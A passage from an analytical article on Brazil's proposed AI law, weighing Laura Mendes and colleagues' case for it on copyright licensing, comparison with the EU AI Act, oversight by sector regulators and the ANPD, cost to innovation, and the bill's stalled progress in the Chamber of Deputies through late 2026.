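No report from the Chamber had addressed them by August 2026. On 3 August, the chair of the media council said everyone was still waiting for the report from Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber. The Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

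Some of the ideas do appear in a separate bill on the SIA that the federal government sent to Congress in December 2025. Marques Junior (2025) reproduces the bill in *Indicação nº 121/2025* for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB). SIA members would have to give Cade any information that might matter for competition law. If Cade had concrete signs of an offence, it could order developers to open the data they had used to train and test high-risk systems. This power is substantial because a competition authority can hardly tell whether a company has shut out its rivals' data without seeing what data the company used. The bill would also require the ANPD to encourage open standards and formats, and it provides for digital literacy programmes.

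Some of this predates the newspaper article, whose phrase about public-interest projects that serve industrial policy closely matches wording that Valente and Martins had already quoted from the Senate's November 2024 draft. In that draft, such projects could qualify for lighter duties, which the two researchers regarded as a loophole. Bioni and colleagues wanted the state to support such projects. The same wording can therefore justify either funding Brazilian AI or reducing its duties, and the Chamber will have to decide which it means.

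The proposal for data spaces has advanced furthest in drafting. In September 2025 Data Privacy Brasil published definitions of data interoperability and "data ecosystems", its name for data spaces, based on joint research with IDP, where Mendes and Bioni both teach. It accepted that data sharing needs its own laws and wanted the AI bill only to lay the foundation. It also proposed a right to refuse to have one's personal data used to train AI, because companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun using their users' data by default. This would give people some control over the training data that had worried Mendes in 2023. But the more people refuse, the less data there is to share, so the proposals would have to balance this control against data sharing.

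The AI bill may not include investment incentives. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise a bill with incentives for data centres but ruled out adding them to the AI bill.

### Copyright

The proposal to fund licences concerns one of the most disputed parts of the Senate text. Articles 62 to 66 require developers to disclose a summary of the protected works they used, allow limited free uses and make developers pay rights holders for other uses. In 2023, Maranhão discussed a different copyright question, who counts as the author of a work made by AI, and thought the courts should work on it before Congress wrote a rule.

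Sérgio Branco, co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, supports transparency but told the media council in August 2026 that the duty to pay could backfire. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires authors to rely on the law of the country where they claim protection. If a company trains its model in a country that allows free use of lawfully accessible works, a Brazilian writer may get nothing, and Brazil loses the investment. Congress could try to charge companies that train abroad, but Branco thought this might conflict with international law.

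He added that large companies can afford licences for huge collections of works, while startups and non-profits may not be able to. A rule meant to make technology companies pay could then protect the biggest of them from competition. The money also would not always reach the people who wrote the books or took the photographs, since many have sold their rights.

Public funding for licences, as Bioni and colleagues proposed, would answer Branco's worry about startups if it were limited to small developers and public research. The article does not say who would qualify. If everyone did, taxpayers would help pay for licences for the companies whose power the article criticises. Branco himself suggested varying the payment rules with a developer's size.

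Paiva considers payment for training data a legitimate question but would leave it out of an AI framework law, because it could overload the bill and distract from economic development and inclusion. The Chamber may also leave it out. By July 2026 the lawyers' institute IAB had taken up the possible removal of the whole copyright section in its *Indicação 76/2026* (2026).

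## Why she says Brazil needs its own framework

In July 2025, Bioni and colleagues, including Mendes, argued that Brazil should copy neither the EU's AI Act nor deregulation designed to attract technology companies. They considered the EU law long, rigid and likely to go out of date. They used Texas as shorthand for the deregulatory strategy, which they thought the Brazilian state of Goiás had imitated. Texas is a loose example, since its governor had signed an AI law banning several harmful uses only the month before. They presented the Senate's text as a Brazilian model for a very unequal country, with existing regulators doing most of the supervision and much of the control applied once a system is in use.

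### Inequality as a reason for a separate law

Mendes had already argued from local conditions when she opened the commission's seminar on 9 June 2022. She said the commission had invited foreign speakers because AI regulation had a universal side, but that Brazil's complex society also mattered. According to the Senado Federal minutes, she said more than 20 hours of public hearings had shown how inequality, discrimination and structural racism could worsen the risks of AI.

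Mendes and Kira repeated the point in December 2023, adding that Black women had the lowest incomes in Brazil and that police brutality disproportionately affected Black people. In addition to inequality, the 2025 article cited dependence on foreign technology as a reason for a strong law.

The premise is sound, because a scoring system that marks down poor neighbourhoods does more damage where more people live in such neighbourhoods and where a refused loan or benefit is harder to replace. That is a good reason for strict rules against discrimination and for regulators with enough money to enforce them, but a weaker one for rules that differ from Europe's. A Brazilian regulator could test a hiring program for racial bias with much the same methods as a Portuguese one. The best example of local conditions changing a rule is still recommendation systems, where Brazil lacked the platform law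 that the EU was relying on.

### How European the bill is

Bioni and colleagues wrote that the Senate's bill was in no way a copy of the European law, so criticisms of the AI Act could not simply be applied to it. In 2023 Mendes and Kira had written that the bill "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects". As similarities, they listed a definition of AI derived from the OECD's, a risk-based approach, a similar list of high-risk uses and bans on practices such as social scoring. But they rejected the view that the bill was a legal transplant or a product of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries.

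These statements are compatible because the earlier one was about the jurists' draft and the later one was about a text that senators had rewritten four times. But the rewriting did not consistently move the bill away from the European approach.

| | 2022 draft | Senate text, 2024 | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Predictions, recommendations and decisions | Adds generated content | Includes generated content |
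| Banned uses | Three, with live biometric identification left to a separate law | Adds autonomous weapons, predicting who will commit crimes, and live biometric identification with exceptions | Eight practices, including some crime prediction and live biometric identification with exceptions; military uses are outside the Act |
| High-risk uses | A list that an authority can update | A list that regulators can extend | A list, plus AI in certain regulated products |
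| Explanation | For anyone a system affects | For people affected by high-risk systems | For significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems |
| Challenge and human review | For decisions with significant effects, though human involvement depends on context | For people affected by high-risk systems | Mainly under data protection law |
| Oversight | An authority chosen by the executive, working with sector regulators | The ANPD coordinates sector regulators | An EU office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |

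The Senate text is closer to the AI Act than the 2022 draft was on generated content, biometric identification and the right to an explanation. The right to an explanation matters most for Mendes's argument, because she and Kira had said that Brazil stood out by guaranteeing rights to individuals, with courts and authorities to enforce them. That difference shrank because the final AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, in Article 86, and a right to complain to an authority, while Brazil's Senate narrowed its own right to an explanation.

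The Brazilian text still differs from European law in putting the right to challenge a decision in the AI law itself. Europeans depend largely on data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. Mendes and Kira had also cited the draft's civil liability rules as a difference. The Senate removed that difference when it dropped the special strict liability for high-risk systems and left most claims to the civil and consumer codes.

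The bill's older rival, PL 21/2020, also had European influences. Cueva told the June 2022 seminar that it had taken inspiration from the European proposal, including for its definition of AI and its attention to risk, and that its decentralised oversight came from the United States. The bill that the commission set out to replace therefore already relied on sector regulators, which the 2025 article calls Brazil's own path, and the later text added a coordinator.

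Brazil's framework is better described as an adaptation of the EU's AI Act than as a copy. Criticisms of the AI Act still apply wherever the two work in the same way. For example, if a list of high-risk uses covers a harmless scheduling tool because a recruiter uses it, the problem is the same in Brazil and the EU.

### Less prescriptive, and controlled after the fact

The article criticizes the AI Act as a tome of more than 200 pages. The official English version has 144, which is still very long. A shorter law is easier to read and amend, but someone has to supply the missing detail later. Until then, a company may know that it must carry out an impact assessment without knowing what the assessment must contain.

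Bioni and colleagues say that the bill gives companies more legal certainty and also that its rules are more malleable. These claims are in tension, though both can hold if regulators publish clear guidance and change it slowly. Even then, every power to revise the high-risk list takes away some of the certainty Mendes had argued for in 2022.

The article also contrasts Europe's "ex ante" model with a Brazilian "ex post" one. The "ex post" label would be wrong for the 2022 draft, because its bans, risk assessment and most other duties applied before a system went into use.

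The label fits the Senate text somewhat better. Senators made the preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems but compulsory for general-purpose and generative ones, and they lengthened the list of bans. High-risk systems still need an algorithmic impact assessment, so a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, would be checked without waiting for it to harm a patient.

The AI Act isn't purely ex ante either, because suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, and authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The difference is one of degree, with Europe specifying more of what a supplier must prove beforehand and Brazil leaving more to regulators who look at particular uses. Brazil's choice is reasonable, but calling it "ex post" overstates how much it differs from Europe's.

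Europe's difficulties lend this argument some support. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for listed uses until as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A Brazilian law that depends on later rules from the ANPD could face the same problem.

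### Sector regulators and the ANPD

Under the Senate text, the agencies that already oversee an industry would also oversee its use of AI. For example, the Central Bank would oversee a bank's credit scores, and the health regulator would oversee diagnostic software. The ANPD would coordinate these agencies and have full powers over activities that have no agency of their own, which would probably include dating apps. Brasil de Fato also reports that the existing agencies would have the main regulatory role.

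Sector regulators have the advantage of knowing their fields. Bank supervisors, for example, understand lending and can tell whether an odd-looking variable in a credit model has a legitimate purpose. The drawback is that a firm selling the same program to banks and hospitals would answer to two agencies and also have to follow the ANPD's general rules. People may also get uneven protection if one agency has a team of data scientists and another has none.

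The contrast with Europe is again weaker than Bioni and colleagues suggest. They call the European model centralised and cite the EU's AI Office and Spain's new AI agency. But the AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models. Member states can name several authorities to supervise other AI systems, and the AI Act generally leaves banks to financial supervisors and medical devices to the bodies that already check them.

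The ANPD had lobbied for a leading role. In its comments on the bill (ANPD, *PL 2338*, 2024), it argued for a coordinated approach and said that its experience with a right that applies across public and private life suited it to the job. The agency has an interest in gaining powers, but its point about its reach is fair. It has since begun to prepare without waiting for Congress. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reports that it is setting up an AI centre to build computing infrastructure and train specialised staff.

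The federal government's separate bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025, reached Congress on 8 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2025), the government said it proposed the bill because the executive had to be ready to implement whichever model Congress adopted. There is probably a constitutional reason too, since only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties.

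The government's bill would put a new council above the ANPD. The heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD would sit on it and approve strategic guidelines for the regulators to implement. The council could also require the regulators to consider new high-risk uses, but the regulators would have to publish an impact analysis and hear the affected groups and industries before adding any. Two advisory committees would include scientists, businesses and civil society, but neither could bind the regulators (text of the bill in Marques Junior).

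Mendes and her co-authors had praised the SIA in July for including such committees. They had also criticised Goiás for giving enforcement to a unit under the state's government secretariat, where politicians could interfere with it. The ministers' council carries a similar but smaller risk. It would not decide individual cases, but a government could write lenient treatment for a favoured industry into the guidelines.

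The government's bill would also give sector regulators the ex ante power to block a high-risk system from the market unless the company had named a qualified person as technically responsible for it.

Supporters of the main bill also thought its provisions on the SIA needed work. In its October 2025 proposals, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) gave the SIA about 20 pages, more than it gave either rights or impact assessments.

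### Innovation, cost and Pix

The oldest objection to the bill is that it comes too early. Defenders of PL 21/2020 concluded that state intervention while AI is still taking shape could inhibit innovation. At the 2022 seminar, Cueva summarised this argument and the opposite one, that the lack of a legal framework creates uncertainty and discourages investment.

Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, took a position between the two. A June 2024 document from the Senate's AI committee (Senado Federal, 2024) cites the court's warning that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. The court wanted flexible rules that lawmakers could revise as the technology changed. The 2025 article's emphasis on a less prescriptive law largely addresses that concern.

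It does less to answer the objection about cost. A ten-person company that sells recruitment software has to document and test its product much as a large competitor does, but with far less revenue to pay for the work. Bioni and colleagues say that flexible rules tend to reduce costs over time, but they don't estimate the initial cost of compliance. The government's SIA bill would let regulators simplify or waive duties for small firms, and would give startups priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision.

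Businesses also wanted a say in how regulators would use these powers. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving employers' confederations three seats in the SIA, according to the Federal Senate's record of Gomes's last statement on amendments.

The article calls the claim that "regulating kills innovation" a false prophecy. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has argued in work with Simon Johnson that technology brings broad prosperity only under the right rules, and in work with James Robinson that the quality of a country's institutions is vital. These arguments about centuries of economic history make it implausible that all regulation is harmful, but they don't show whether the benefits of this bill's duties outweigh the burdens.

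The authors then weaken their own reply by citing the warning of Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that a rigid ex ante model may be making Europe less competitive. If he is right, regulation can hold back innovation, and the question is which rules do so. Opponents could use the same warning against the parts of the Brazilian bill that apply before a system reaches the market.

The article's main Brazilian example is Pix, an instant payment system that the Central Bank launched in November 2020 and that most Brazilians now use. Bioni and colleagues attribute Pix to a strong regulatory environment and cooperation between the Central Bank and financial institutions. They say the AI bill follows the same logic through co-regulation and sandboxes.

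Pix is a counterexample to the claim that a regulator can only slow things down. But the Central Bank did much more than regulate Pix. It built and runs the central infrastructure, required the larger banks to join and made transfers free for individuals in most cases. The AI bill would have the ANPD write rules for products that other people build. A public computing centre or a shared Portuguese-language model that companies could build on would be a closer equivalent to Pix. Either would be more like the article's proposals for public investment than the duties in the bill.

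The example also fits poorly with the preference for ex post control, because institutions had to pass the Central Bank's tests before they could offer Pix. Those checks probably helped people trust it. If anything, Pix shows that a technology can spread quickly under strict initial rules when a capable public body also supplies it.

### The texts she rejected

Mendes and Kira called the pared-down version by former science minister Marcos Pontes a setback, which was fair in comparison with the jurists' draft. His version would have denied someone refused a loan the new right to an explanation, and freed the bank from most of the duties that made an explanation possible.

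They went further and called impact assessments "the foundation of any risk-based approach". That is too strong, since a law can also grade risk by listing dangerous uses and setting standards for each. Pontes's version would have left Brazilians with the older, narrower protection of the data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing but does not guarantee that a human will do it.

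Goiás passed its AI law in 2025, and some people began to promote it as an alternative to the federal bill. Bioni and colleagues object that the law refers to the rights of AI developers and operators when it should protect the people affected by AI. They add that it devotes two chapters to attracting data centres and hints at simpler environmental rules for them.

This account of the law's priorities is persuasive, but it omits that the law also encourages open-source AI, which the article wants the federal government to support. It also leaves out that Brazil's constitution reserves civil law and data protection to the federal Congress. Goiás could promote an industry, but it could not have enacted most of the rights and liability rules in the jurists' draft.

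The criticism is stronger against those who would make the Goiás law national. Congress does have the power to protect people affected by AI, so it would have no such excuse for leaving them out. The article's comparison with Texas is mostly rhetoric, but deputies would have to answer its practical question about who gets to use the computing power in subsidised data centres.

### The bill in December 2026

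The Chamber of Deputies gave the bill to a special committee, which was holding hearings by September 2025. Deputy Luísa Canziani opened one on 16 September (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*). In June 2026 the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, told a forum in Lisbon that Brazil needed a "living law" on AI (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA*, 2026). The phrase suggests that he shares the concern, raised in the 2025 article, about rules going out of date.

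A few days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Ribeiro had not finished his text and that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate. That made sense because any changes deputies make go back to senators for a final decision. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections. By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias. No Chamber vote had been reported by early December.

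Some of what Mendes wants has advanced separately. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes audits for algorithmic discrimination and human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). But on 24 November the Chamber again postponed its vote on the digital markets bill (Altoé's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026)).

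On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to begin on 23 December. The 2027 budget was a main priority. Deputies gave urgent status to 16 bills that day, including one on taxing data-centre services (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*).

Newly elected deputies take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate or the president, so both the AI bill and the government's SIA bill would survive. The special committee would dissolve, and the new Chamber would have to create another or find a different route to a vote.
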